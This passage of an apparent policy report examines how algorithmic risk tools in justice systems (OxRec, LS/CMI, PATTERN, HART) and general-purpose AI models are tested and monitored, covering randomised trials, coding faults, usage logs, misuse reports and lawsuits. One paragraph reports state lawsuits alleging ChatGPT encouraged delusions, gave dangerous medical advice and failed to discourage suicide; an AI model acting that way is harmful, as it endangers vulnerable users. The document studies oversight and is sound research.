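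Virginia is the most closely studied case. In the early 2000s its courts began scoring people convicted of non-violent felonies, so that judges could divert low-risk people from jail or prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) tested whether the recommendations influenced judges. They compared people who scored just below the cut-off, and so were recommended for diversion, with otherwise almost identical people who scored just above it. Those recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of all the people recommended for diversion.

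That comparison shows that the recommendation mattered near the cut-off, but not whether the tool changed sentencing overall. To measure the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared how sentences changed after Virginia adopted the tool for people it covered and people it did not. This removes any trend that affected both groups, but assumes that nothing else changed for only one of them. The overall effect on incarceration was close to zero. Judges sent more high-risk people and fewer low-risk people to prison, but the researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

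Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders to allow longer sentences for those at high risk. People who scored just above the cut-off received sentences 34% longer than people just below it, but average sentences fell, which the tool's designers did not intend. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges from political blame if someone they treated leniently went on to reoffend.

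### What the wider literature adds

A review of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), as summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, is more favourable to the tools. It found that their use was associated with less incarceration (an odds ratio of 0.63) and less reoffending (0.85). If 50% of people were jailed without the tools, the first ratio would correspond to 39% with them. If 40% reoffended without the tools, the second would correspond to 36% with them.

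More than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the overall evidence as weak. The experience of Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, illustrates how hard it is to isolate a tool's effect. The county adopted the Public Safety Assessment in June 2014, and a study of more than 60,000 people's cases by the research organisation MDRC found less use of money bail with no increase in new crime or missed court dates. Arnold Ventures, which funded the tool, reported these results in *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release*. But the county had also trained its judges and changed related policies, so the study measured the combined effect of these reforms. The tool might have been essential, or it might have prompted changes that judges could have made without it.

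The results of the reviewed studies and the Dane County trial may differ partly because counties adopt tools when they already want to jail fewer people. A randomised trial removes that influence because the commissioner's attitude to jail is the same in both groups.

### When judges override the tool

When judges in Virginia departed from the tool's recommendations, they tended to favor young defendants. Age is among the best predictors of reoffending, so young people tend to have high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. After Virginia adopted the tool, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that it would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

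A judge could defend those overrides on the grounds that the score measures danger, while a sentence also has to reflect blame. An algorithm's designer might still count them as mistakes. Stevenson and Doleac therefore argue that simulations such as the New York bail study may overstate how often judges predict badly. Their argument is weaker for New York, where blame was not supposed to affect bail, though judges there may still have been reluctant to jail teenagers.

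In Virginia, judges were more likely to be lenient towards white defendants with high risk scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities did not measurably change across the state, but they grew in the courts where the tool seemed to have the most influence. The increase was partly due to Black defendants having higher scores to begin with and partly due to how judges used the tool. Checking only the formula would have missed the second cause.

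Some overrides draw on useful information. Angelova and colleagues found a small group of bail judges who beat the algorithm. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the study, these judges were less likely than weaker judges to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not an especially good predictor of misconduct.

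How much judges use a tool also varies from court to court. *Judging Risk*, which combines Virginia sentencing data with a survey of judges, found that judges differed both in how they used the tool and in what they thought of it. Stevenson and Doleac found that use of the tool declined over time, as it had in Kentucky and Texas. Judges in these American courts seem to have come to rely on the tools less, contrary to the common worry that staff will come to rely on an algorithm without thinking. A probation officer who has a heavy caseload and whose manager audits overrides might behave quite differently from an independent judge.

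### No equivalent trial in the UK

There appears to be no published randomised trial of a reoffending tool in use in the UK. The Ministry of Justice has tested the accuracy of its predictors but has not published a study of whether officers who see the scores make better decisions than officers who do not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the high-quality studies of tools in use as overwhelmingly American. American results are a poor substitute for UK evidence because the decisions differ so much. An American bail judge makes one choice in a few minutes, while a UK probation officer may use a score to plan months of supervision.

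HMPPS could run a trial without denying anyone a service. When it replaces a system such as OASys, it usually cannot switch every office on the same day. If it chose at random which offices switched first, researchers could compare early offices with late ones until the rollout ended. They could see whether risk levels, recalls to prison and time spent on paperwork changed, although serious reoffending would take longer to measure.

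### Trials of general-purpose models

Researchers have tested general-purpose models in the same way. These tests are often quicker because schools and software companies can measure results in weeks. Three randomised trials of AI tutors, reported in 2026, had very different results.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use of Google's Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. Stronger pupils gained the most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning site, with an AI tutor. Students seldom used the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu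 and colleagues, October 2026) compared sections of the same course at a US university, across 30 instructors. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 36th percentile.

We cannot rank the tutors from these trials, because the students, subjects and measures of success all differed. Google was also testing its own product. But the results vary too much to support a general verdict on whether AI tutors improve learning. In Sierra Leone a teacher led the sessions, while in Tennessee students used the tutor only if they chose to click on it. A developer could not find out which of these a school would do by testing its model on maths problems, even thousands of them.

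Trials with software developers have been just as mixed. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled experiments on 4,867 developers at three companies and found that a coding assistant raised the number of tasks they completed by about 26%. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of 246 tasks done by 16 developers on projects they knew well. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. This is a good reason not to evaluate a tool by asking its users, which is how Avon and Somerset Police evaluated their dashboards.

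When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, it estimated in February 2026 that the original developers now took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. METR doubted this estimate because many developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. Models have improved a great deal since, so none of these figures describes today's tools. But the difficulty METR ran into has probably grown, because once people depend on a tool, few are willing to join the group that has to work without it. An organisation that wants a fair trial should therefore run it before the tool becomes routine.

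Trials of language models in dangerous biology have found a similar gap between tests and practice. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices sets of questions to answer on a computer. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those without. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial that Active Site, a research organisation, ran in a physical laboratory in the summer of 2025 with 153 novices. The main series of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those with only the internet.

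This is weak reassurance. Only about nine people finished the series, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect, and the group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The models dated from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. Still, a developer that had seen only the computer-based results would have expected a much larger difference in the laboratory.

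### What a deployer would have to test

In all these trials, the effect depended on the setting as well as the tool. The Public Safety Assessment calculates its risk scores the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction uses its own rules to turn them into a bail recommendation. In Dane County the recommendations involved more cash bail than the commissioner wanted, and in Utah less than the judges wanted. Testing the scores alone could not have predicted both results, because they also depended on local rules and judges. Similarly, a developer can measure how accurately its language model summarises an interview, but only the probation service can find out whether officers check the summary and whether they choose different risk levels after reading it.

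A rule that makes the developer responsible for all testing would therefore leave out the evidence that matters most to the people affected. A more sensible rule would require the developer to test the model's abilities and the deployer to test its effects, at least where a decision can deprive someone of their liberty. The deployer's tests need not be expensive. Dane County assigned cases by whether a number was odd or even, and a probation service could use the same method to decide which interviews the software writes up. Within a few weeks, it could compare errors in the notes, the time officers spent and the risk levels they assigned.

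Outcomes such as reoffending take too long to measure for models that change within months. Dane County, for example, began its trial in mid-2017 and received the final report in January 2024. One remedy is for the service to permanently handle a small random share of cases without the software, so that each new model has a comparison group from its first day. The service would still have to watch for officers carrying habits from one group of cases to the other. In Dane County, a commissioner who had read hundreds of printouts could have begun applying the tool's logic to cases without one, which would have hidden part of the tool's effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited their analysis to first arrests partly to make such spillovers less of a concern.

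Almost no trial is large enough to detect a change in the rate of a rare harm. Suppose that one assessment in 10,000 is followed by a particular kind of serious harm, and that a new tool doubles the rate. A trial would need about 235,000 assessments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The two groups combined would be roughly the number of OASys assessments that staff complete in England and Wales in a year. By the end of the trial, the tool would probably have contributed to more than 20 extra cases of the harm it was meant to prevent. Nobody could ethically wait for a biological attack to happen, so researchers test novices on harmless tasks and have to judge how much they can infer about the real danger from success at those tasks.

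## Investigations of tools that went wrong

Validation studies and trials usually assume that the software in use calculates the score its designers intended. In the Netherlands the software failed to do so for seven years, and in Scotland some wrong results dated back ten years. Official documents from both countries describe the faults in enough detail to show why they lasted so long and how little work it would have taken to find them.

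### Three coding faults in the Netherlands

Three organisations carry out probation work in the Netherlands, and one of their main jobs is to advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people. From 2018, their staff had to use OxRec, a tool that Oxford researchers had developed, whenever they prepared this advice. A probation officer entered 13 facts about the person, such as age, income and drug use. The tool then estimated the person's chances of any reoffending and of violent reoffending, and gave a risk band for each. For any reoffending, a chance below 30% was low, 30% to 50% was medium, and above 50% was high. Staff used the tool about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

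The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate chose probation for its first investigation of algorithms, which ran from January to October 2025. It examined the tool's code, design documents and change history. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026) reports three coding faults that had been present since the tool was introduced.

In the most serious error, the program swapped OxRec's two formulas, using the one for prisoners on people who were not in prison and the other on prisoners. This made prisoners' scores too low and other people's too high.

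The program also treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been there. Because of the swap, these people still got the prisoners' formula, which was the right one for them. Correcting only the swap would have given this group wrong scores.

The third fault was that the program used a weight of 0.512 for drug misuse in the general reoffending formula, instead of the published 0.571. In the kind of model OxRec uses, that lowers a drug user's estimated rate of reoffending by about 6%.

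OxRec's developers had published the whole formula, including its weights, in a scientific journal. Answering questions from a member of the Dutch lower house, the responsible minister cited this openness as a reason for confidence that the probation service understood the tool (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming*, 2020). But nobody had checked that the program matched the published formula.

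### Swedish weights and two missing facts

OxRec's weights came from data on 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Dutch probation officers applied them to prisoners, people with community sentences and unconvicted suspects. Before the launch, the developers tested the formula on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. The AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden, and the formula predicted far too much reoffending. The developers scaled down everyone's predictions by the same factor, which corrected the average but could not improve the ranking of people by risk.

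They could have estimated new weights from the Dutch data instead. They had strong reason to, because 11 of the 13 facts were defined differently in the two countries. In the Swedish data, for example, a person had a job if they did at least four hours of paid work a month. Dutch staff also counted people who did voluntary work or looked after children as having a job.

The Dutch version also left out two factors that the original formula used. The probation service dropped migration background to avoid discriminating directly by ethnicity. Instead, the program gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for being a migrant, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had been migrants. The Dutch test data contained nothing on severe mental illness, so the program scored everyone as if they had none. Officers had no way to enter such an illness, so a person with psychosis got too low a score.

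These substitutions can be reasonable when researchers want a population average, but they cause errors when a court wants to know about one person. The usual way to remove a fact from the formula is to re-estimate all the other weights, because each weight depends on which other facts are included.

In the Dutch validation study, researchers tested the formula before the probation service put its own program into use, so they could not have found the program's coding faults. Repeating the study every few years would have helped only if the researchers had taken their scores from the live system.

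### How many risk bands were wrong

To measure how the errors affected scores, the Inspectorate generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. It calculated the score for each combination both as the developers intended and as the probation service's program did.

| Outcome predicted | Right band | Band too low | Band too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reoffending | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
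| Violent reoffending | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

For general reoffending, the program underestimated the risk in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it overestimated, the average error was 6.2 points, and some errors in both directions exceeded 15 points. Swapping the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners caused smaller errors in the violence scores because the two violence formulas are more alike.

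The Inspectorate's figure of about 21% of cases comes from a simulation that contained no real cases. The simulation gave every combination of answers equal weight, whether it fits thousands of Dutch suspects or none, so the true share could be higher or lower. The 21% also includes the effect of the two missing facts, although the government later attributed the whole figure to faults in the software. No published figure separates the two causes.

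According to the Inspectorate's press statement, published in English as Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), assessments were wrong in approximately a quarter of the probation service's recommendations. The statement does not explain why this differs from 21%. It may count a case as wrong if either the general band or the violence band was wrong. The total would then be between 21%, if every error in the violence band fell in a case whose general band was also wrong, and 27%, if the errors never overlapped. The press office may also have simply rounded up. When a member of parliament asked about the quarter, the minister replied with the figures of 21% and 6%, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026).

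### The criticism of 2020

In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued in a Dutch legal journal that OxRec could lead to ethnic profiling. One of the 13 facts it uses is a neighbourhood score based on the person's postcode. Because some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background, the score can partly stand in for ethnicity, even though ethnicity is not one of the 13 facts.

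The minister replied that the neighbourhood score selected people by social and economic status, not by ethnicity. This did not answer the objection, because a measure of social and economic status can also be a measure of ethnicity. The minister also told parliament that research had shown the score improved predictions. The probation service, defending the tool in the same journal as Van Dijck, said the score changed a person's result by only 0 to 2% on average.

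The Inspectorate counted that small effect against the probation service. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality, and accepts them in a risk profile only under strict conditions, including evidence that they substantially improve the profile. The service had never compared OxRec with a version without these two factors, and in five years it had taken no steps to measure or prevent discrimination. Nobody yet knows whether the tool discriminates, and the government has promised to investigate.

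Van Dijck's criticism was not about the code. But testing the criticism properly would have meant calculating real people's scores with and without the neighbourhood score, and an analyst who compared the results with the scores on file might well have noticed that they did not match.

European data protection law also requires a written assessment of the privacy risks before an organisation profiles people in this way. The service had none for OxRec or for the three tools it used for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Its assessment of its advice process as a whole did not mention algorithms. The service had also concluded that OxRec was not AI because it does not keep learning, but the Inspectorate considers it a high-risk system under the EU AI Act.

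### What probation officers were told

Training material told probation officers that OxRec was meant to support their judgement, and that they could depart from its result if they gave reasons. A training podcast was less balanced, telling them that their own judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that an officer who disagreed with the tool's band could check whether the score was only a point or two from the next one, and adjust their judgement accordingly. The tool's average error for general reoffending was about five points.

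The software displayed OxRec's result immediately before prompting the officer for their own conclusion, and automatically copied the result into the report. It did not show which facts had raised or lowered the score, so an officer who thought 34% was too low for a particular man could not find out what had produced that score.

Officers' final judgements matched OxRec's band 78% of the time. That alone does not show that they deferred to the tool, because people can agree with a tool they have never seen, as the Dane County commissioner often did. Other evidence suggests that the tool had some influence. Researchers at VU Amsterdam found that OxRec's score and the person's criminal history were the factors most closely tied to officers' conclusions. Of the five officers the inspectors interviewed, some said they gave the score as much weight as their own assessment, or that it could settle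 a doubtful case. Others said they still had to justify their conclusions in full. Five interviews are too few to show which view was more common.

Nobody in the three organisations was responsible for the tools as a whole, and knowledge about them was scattered. The service had no schedule for revalidating them and too few software tests to catch a swapped formula. Officers also rarely learned whether the people they assessed reoffended, which was one reason the service had wanted an algorithm. They therefore had little chance of noticing in their daily work that the algorithm was wrong.

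### The pause

The Inspectorate warned the probation service's directors in July 2025. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the findings became public. The government said the service needed time to agree on new ways of working because so many officers relied on the tool. At the usual rate, staff would have used OxRec roughly 25,000 more times between the warning and the pause.

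According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), probation officers now assess risk without OxRec, and measures such as review by a second officer are meant to protect quality. The probation service intends to bring the tool back once it has verified the software and made the other improvements. The ministry also reported that its high-risk systems and other influential algorithms had been in the national algorithm register since the end of 2025. OxRec was still missing from the register during the investigation, so the public could not have looked it up there for most of the time it was in use. Even if it had been registered, the entry would probably have described the published formula and not the faults.

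The ministry holds that nobody can establish whether the errors changed any advice, because nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgement after the fact. This is true of a single case, but the service could still look for a pattern across many cases. If it has kept the answers officers entered, it could recalculate every score since 2018, count the people who got a wrong band, and check how often officers' conclusions matched the wrong band rather than the right one. The Inspectorate found 97 published court judgments that refer to OxRec's estimates, and those cases would be a sensible place to start.

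In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the government answered that it knew of no case in which an algorithm's estimate had demonstrably led to an unjustly harsh punishment. This offers little reassurance, because the Inspectorate had not examined the effect on advice or sentences, and the government did not think that effect could be examined.

### Scotland's stuck risk levels

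Social workers and prison staff in Scotland use the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), a successor to the LSI-R questionnaire. Their assessments inform sentencing, access to courses and decisions about release. They began with a paper form in 2006, and a computer version followed in 2010. The program adds up the answers and converts the total into one of five risk levels, from very low to very high.

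On 13 January 2022, a member of prison staff told the system's helpdesk that one assessment looked wrong, according to the Scottish Government's *SPS correspondence*. The Risk Management Authority, the public body that oversees risk assessment in Scotland, informed the government 11 days later. Investigators did not establish until late February that other users had the same problem. They wrote a test that searched the whole database for it.

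The justice secretary, Keith Brown, gave parliament the results of the test on 3 March (*Justice system approach to risk assessment*, 2022). In some assessments the risk level had stuck at the first value the program calculated, so if a social worker entered new information that raised the score from medium to high, the screen could still show "medium". The test found that the score and the level did not match in 1,317 of 103,394 assessments. Of the mismatched assessments, 285 belonged to open cases and 1,032 to closed ones, some dating from 2012, according to the Scottish Parliament's *Risk management in the justice system* (2022).

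Some newspapers and broadcasters misinterpreted these figures. STV News' *Eight life prisoners temporarily released 'had wrong risk score'* gives the total as 1,317 out of 24,000, or more than 5%, but 24,000 was only the number of open cases, and the correct share is about 1.3%. The Herald reported that up to 780 prisoners might have been released after an error. It seems to have added the 285 open cases to 495 closed ones, but a person with an open case may still be in prison, and a risk level that stuck too high would not have helped anyone get released.

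The 495 were the closed cases in which staff had left the displayed level alone. In the other 537, a social worker had overridden it. Brown presented the overrides as professional judgement, but acknowledged that someone would have to read each case to see whether the override had dealt with the error. A social worker might have changed the level for an unrelated reason, such as something the questionnaire does not cover. If many social workers did notice that the level was wrong, their overrides protected the people in those cases but also helped to hide the fault, because they could correct the level without calling the helpdesk.

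While investigating, officials reviewed old helpdesk calls and software change records and found what seemed to be a second fault, in the scoring of alcohol and drug use, which probably made scores too high. The government then told social workers to return to the paper form and review every open case. It later hired a firm to examine the whole system for defects. According to the Scottish Government's *Disclosure of Leidos Report*, the firm's report was a functional specification, a description of what each part of a program is supposed to do. Testers need one before they can tell whether a program is working.

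### What the Scottish review found

When Brown spoke to parliament, staff had reported back on about 150 cases and identified no danger to the public. The Conservative justice spokesman, Jamie Greene, objected that the minister could not yet know whether the mistake had caused harm. He was right at that point, because nearly half the open cases and all the closed ones had not yet been reviewed.

The Scottish Government's *Scoring error in the LS/CMI system* (2022) records that by April officials had finished reviewing the 285 open cases and found no public protection issue in any of them. They had also checked eight affected cases in which life prisoners had received their first temporary release, and again found no danger. Seven of these prisoners were in custody and one had been on licence since 2019. The Risk Management Authority was still reviewing the wider set of cases.

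This is reasonable evidence that the fault did little harm to the public in the open cases, but much weaker evidence that it did little harm to the people assessed. Someone whose level had stuck at "high" after their score fell might have waited longer for release or for a place on a course, and a review of danger to the public would not cover that harm. When asked how many prisoners had levels that were too high and how many had levels that were too low, the government referred both questions to the continuing review.

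### Recalculating a sample of records

Either country could have found its fault with a simple routine check. A clerk picks some records at random, works out each result by hand from the published rules, and compares it with what the program produced. If a share *p* of all records is wrong, the chance of finding at least one error among *n* records is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

In Scotland, the level did not match the score in 1,317 of 103,394 records, or about 1.27%. A random sample of 300 records would have had about a 98% chance of containing at least one mismatch. A clerk could have checked the sample by looking up each score in a table of levels, which would have taken ten hours at two minutes a record.

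For the Netherlands, if *p* is 21%, a sample of 20 cases would have had about a 99% chance of containing at least one case in the wrong band. This figure is less certain because the 21% is a share of possible combinations of answers rather than of real cases, and because part of it comes from the two missing facts, which a clerk following the probation service's own instructions would not have counted as errors. If the coding faults alone put only 10% of real cases in the wrong band, a sample of 20 would have had an 88% chance of revealing the problem, and a sample of 40 would have had a chance of nearly 99%.

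The clerk could have done even better by comparing percentages instead of bands. The Inspectorate found that the program's estimate of general reoffending was always at least slightly wrong, so one or two careful calculations would probably have revealed the error.

Recalculation works as a check only when there is a correct answer that someone can calculate. A formula with fixed weights has one, but a language model's summary of an interview generally does not. Recalculation also finds only errors in calculation. It would not have shown the Dutch service that its Swedish weights were out of date, and it would not show a prisoner's lawyer that an assessor had entered the wrong offence.

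### PATTERN and HART

The First Step Act of 2018 required the US Justice Department to create a risk assessment for federal prisoners, and the department introduced PATTERN the following year. A prisoner's risk level under PATTERN affects whether they can use credits earned through courses and work to leave prison early. The same Act requires the Attorney General to review the tool every year, validate it statistically and publish the results. The review must also examine whether people with the same risk level reoffend at different rates depending on their demographic group.

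The National Institute of Justice, the department's research agency, published such a review in December 2021. It found coding errors in the version then in use, and the department moved to a corrected one. PATTERN's errors became known within about two years of its launch, compared with seven for OxRec. The review also found that PATTERN tended to overestimate general reoffending among Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners compared with white prisoners. An annual review can force a department to publish a problem like this, but not to solve it. The department could not fix the overestimates as it had fixed the coding errors, because measures of fairness can conflict, as they did for COMPAS.

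From 2016, Durham Constabulary in England used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to help custody officers decide which suspects could join a programme that let them avoid prosecution. HART combined 509 decision trees, built from about 104,000 past custody records, to predict whether a person would commit a serious offence, a less serious one or none within two years. The force let outsiders examine the tool to an unusual degree. The legal scholar Marion Oswald described how it worked in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment Policing Models* (2018), written with colleagues who included a senior Durham manager and the criminologist who built the model. They explained that its designers had deliberately made it more likely to overrate a suspect's risk than to miss a dangerous person. They also discussed the danger of using postcodes, which Van Dijck raised about OxRec two years later.

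Durham, which had been examining HART, stopped using it in 2020, citing the resources needed to keep refining and updating the model to the standard that legal and ethical oversight required. No investigation had found that the software was miscalculating scores. The Dutch service, by contrast, kept its tool for years, partly because it was doing almost none of that upkeep. A public body that compares the cost of a risk tool with the cost of staff judgement should therefore include the cost of checking the tool, because leaving it out makes the most neglected tools look like the best value.

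### How faults come to light

The people who found the faults in Scotland and the Netherlands had information that others lacked. The Scottish user saw a score and a level on the same screen that contradicted each other, and the Dutch inspectors had the source code. Judges, defendants and most probation officers saw only the final result, and a wrong result of 35% looks as plausible as a correct one of 40%. OxRec's errors were large enough to move people into another band but too small to look wrong.

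Complaints from the people assessed were also unlikely to expose either fault. A man who thinks his score is unfair can dispute the facts about his life, but he would have to know the correct formula and recalculate his score to discover that the program had used the wrong formula. He would have even less reason to check if the error had lowered his score, as most of the Dutch errors did.

Investigations of this kind cannot establish how often risk tools go wrong. The Dutch inspectors examined the software of four risk tools, OxRec and the three for sexual offending, and found coding faults in one. They had chosen these tools because of the harm that errors could do, and people had already raised concerns about OxRec. Even if the four had been chosen at random, one faulty tool in four would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 81%. Officials learned of Scotland's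 fault because one person called a helpdesk, and nobody can count the faults that have not been reported. An inspectorate could estimate the rate by drawing tools at random from a public register and recalculating a few hundred records from each.

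## What can be observed of general-purpose models in use

A clerk who recalculated a few records each month would probably have found the faults in OxRec and LS/CMI within weeks. But those checks would not have shown whether officers relied on the scores or what happened to the people assessed. Full monitoring covers four things, and different people can observe each one.

| What to watch | Who can see it for a risk tool | Who can see it for a general-purpose model |
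|---|---|---|
| Whether the software works as specified | Anyone with the formula and the answers that staff entered | The developer, for faults in its servers; the deployer, for errors in the output, if it has something to check them against |
| Who uses it and for what | The service, from its own case records | The developer, if it hosts the model; nobody, if people download it |
| How people act on its output | The service, which holds both the score and the decision | The deployer, if the use is part of its work; otherwise only the user |
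| What happens to those affected | Analysts who join case records to conviction records | Usually nobody |

An observable problem can still go unnoticed if no one checks for it. The Dutch probation service had everything it needed to check OxRec's calculations but did not check them for seven years. Rost reports that American courts have no systematic way to report or investigate a sentencing tool's errors, that no body monitors the tools across states, and that jurisdictions do not share performance data. By contrast, American makers of medical devices must report malfunctions and injuries to a federal regulator, which keeps a database of them.

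A probation service can link a person's risk score to the officer's decision and the person's conviction record. For a general-purpose model, the equivalent records are held by different parties or do not exist.

### Faults in the software

A hosted language model can have the same kind of hidden fault as OxRec. In August and September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. Anthropic explained in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that its tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them find the cause. Users' complaints led the company to investigate, and it had most of the fixes in place by mid-September,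 about six weeks after the first bug appeared.

An engineer can check whether a request reached the right server, much as a clerk can check a sum. But the model's answer has no single correct version, so to check the answers, a deployer has to compare a sample of them with a source outside the model, such as recordings of probation interviews.

### What conversations reveal

Developers that host their own models have a record of what people type. Having staff read it would invade users' privacy, so developers have built software that summarises patterns of use across many conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain Anthropic's version in *Clio* (2024). A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. The software groups similar summaries, gives each group a title, and discards groups that come from too few users. A model then checks what remains for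 private information. The researchers tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose topics they already knew, and it reproduced the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

In a similar OpenAI study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to classify more than a million conversations without anyone reading them. By mid-2025 over 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work, and only 4.2% concerned programming. In 49% of messages, people were asking for information or advice. If someone asks whether to stop taking a medicine, the log records the question and the answer, but OpenAI cannot see what the person does next.

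These are the developers' own studies, and outsiders cannot rerun them on the same conversations. OpenAI also left out users who gave an age under 18, people who had refused to let it train on their chats, and business accounts, so its figures would not include a probation officer who summarised interviews on a work account.

### Companionship

Google's model card recommends Gemini 3 Pro for coding, long documents and agents, and gives no indication that many young people treat such models as friends. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, according to 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026).

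This kind of use looks much rarer in developers' logs. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of conversations with Claude. Both figures can be right, because Gallup counted people and Anthropic counted conversations. If 1,000 people have 100 conversations each, and 0.5% of those 100,000 conversations are for companionship, that makes 500, enough for 330 people to have had at least one. Gallup also included teenagers, whom Anthropic does not allow to use Claude, and did not limit its questions to one product. A developer that looked only at shares of conversations could easily conclude that hardly anyone uses its model this way.

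In one survey, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness than those who did not. The survey cannot show whether the AI made them lonelier or whether lonely people were more likely to try it, and a developer's logs could not show this either.

Risk assessment tools are also put to second uses. HMPPS, for example, used its violence estimates in decisions about prison security, but someone there had to approve that use and build the connection. A fifteen-year-old can start confiding in a homework assistant without anyone's approval, and the school that supplied the assistant may never find out.

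### Misuse reports, incident databases and lawsuits

Developers publish some of what they find when they search for uses they forbid. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (October 2026), the Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread so far that officials denied them.

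OpenAI could trace the effects of these campaigns because propaganda has to be public to work. It could not do the same if someone used ChatGPT to plan how to frighten a witness. Reports like this give no rate of misuse, since they cover only the campaigns that the company caught. A developer that searches hard for misuse will have more to report than one that doesn't, and may look worse as a result.

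Public incident databases depend mostly on news coverage. The OECD's database has an entry on OxRec, *Dutch Probation Service Suspends Faulty AI Recidivism Algorithm*, with a summary written by an AI system. The summary describes the tool's assessments as discriminatory, but the Dutch Inspectorate did not establish that they were. The database can help researchers find cases, but it could hardly have been used to warn anyone about OxRec, because the tool's coding faults became public only on the day the probation service suspended it.

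Lawsuits can expose harms that do not appear in developers' logs. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), the states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

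No court has yet ruled on these claims. But a lawsuit is one of the few places where a conversation log can be matched with its outcome, because a court can order a company to produce conversations and a family can testify about what happened next. This happens long after the harm, and only for people who sued or whose cases came to a prosecutor's attention. Nobody can work out from a dozen lawsuits how common the harm is among hundreds of millions of users.

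In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI cannot tell from its logs how many of them later harmed themselves, or whether ChatGPT made this more or less likely.

### Duties to report incidents

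The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, and the EU's AI Act now require developers to report the most serious incidents to a public body. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois as having passed similar laws. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the EU's voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the European Commission could enforce the duties for general-purpose models only from August 2026.

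| | California, SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
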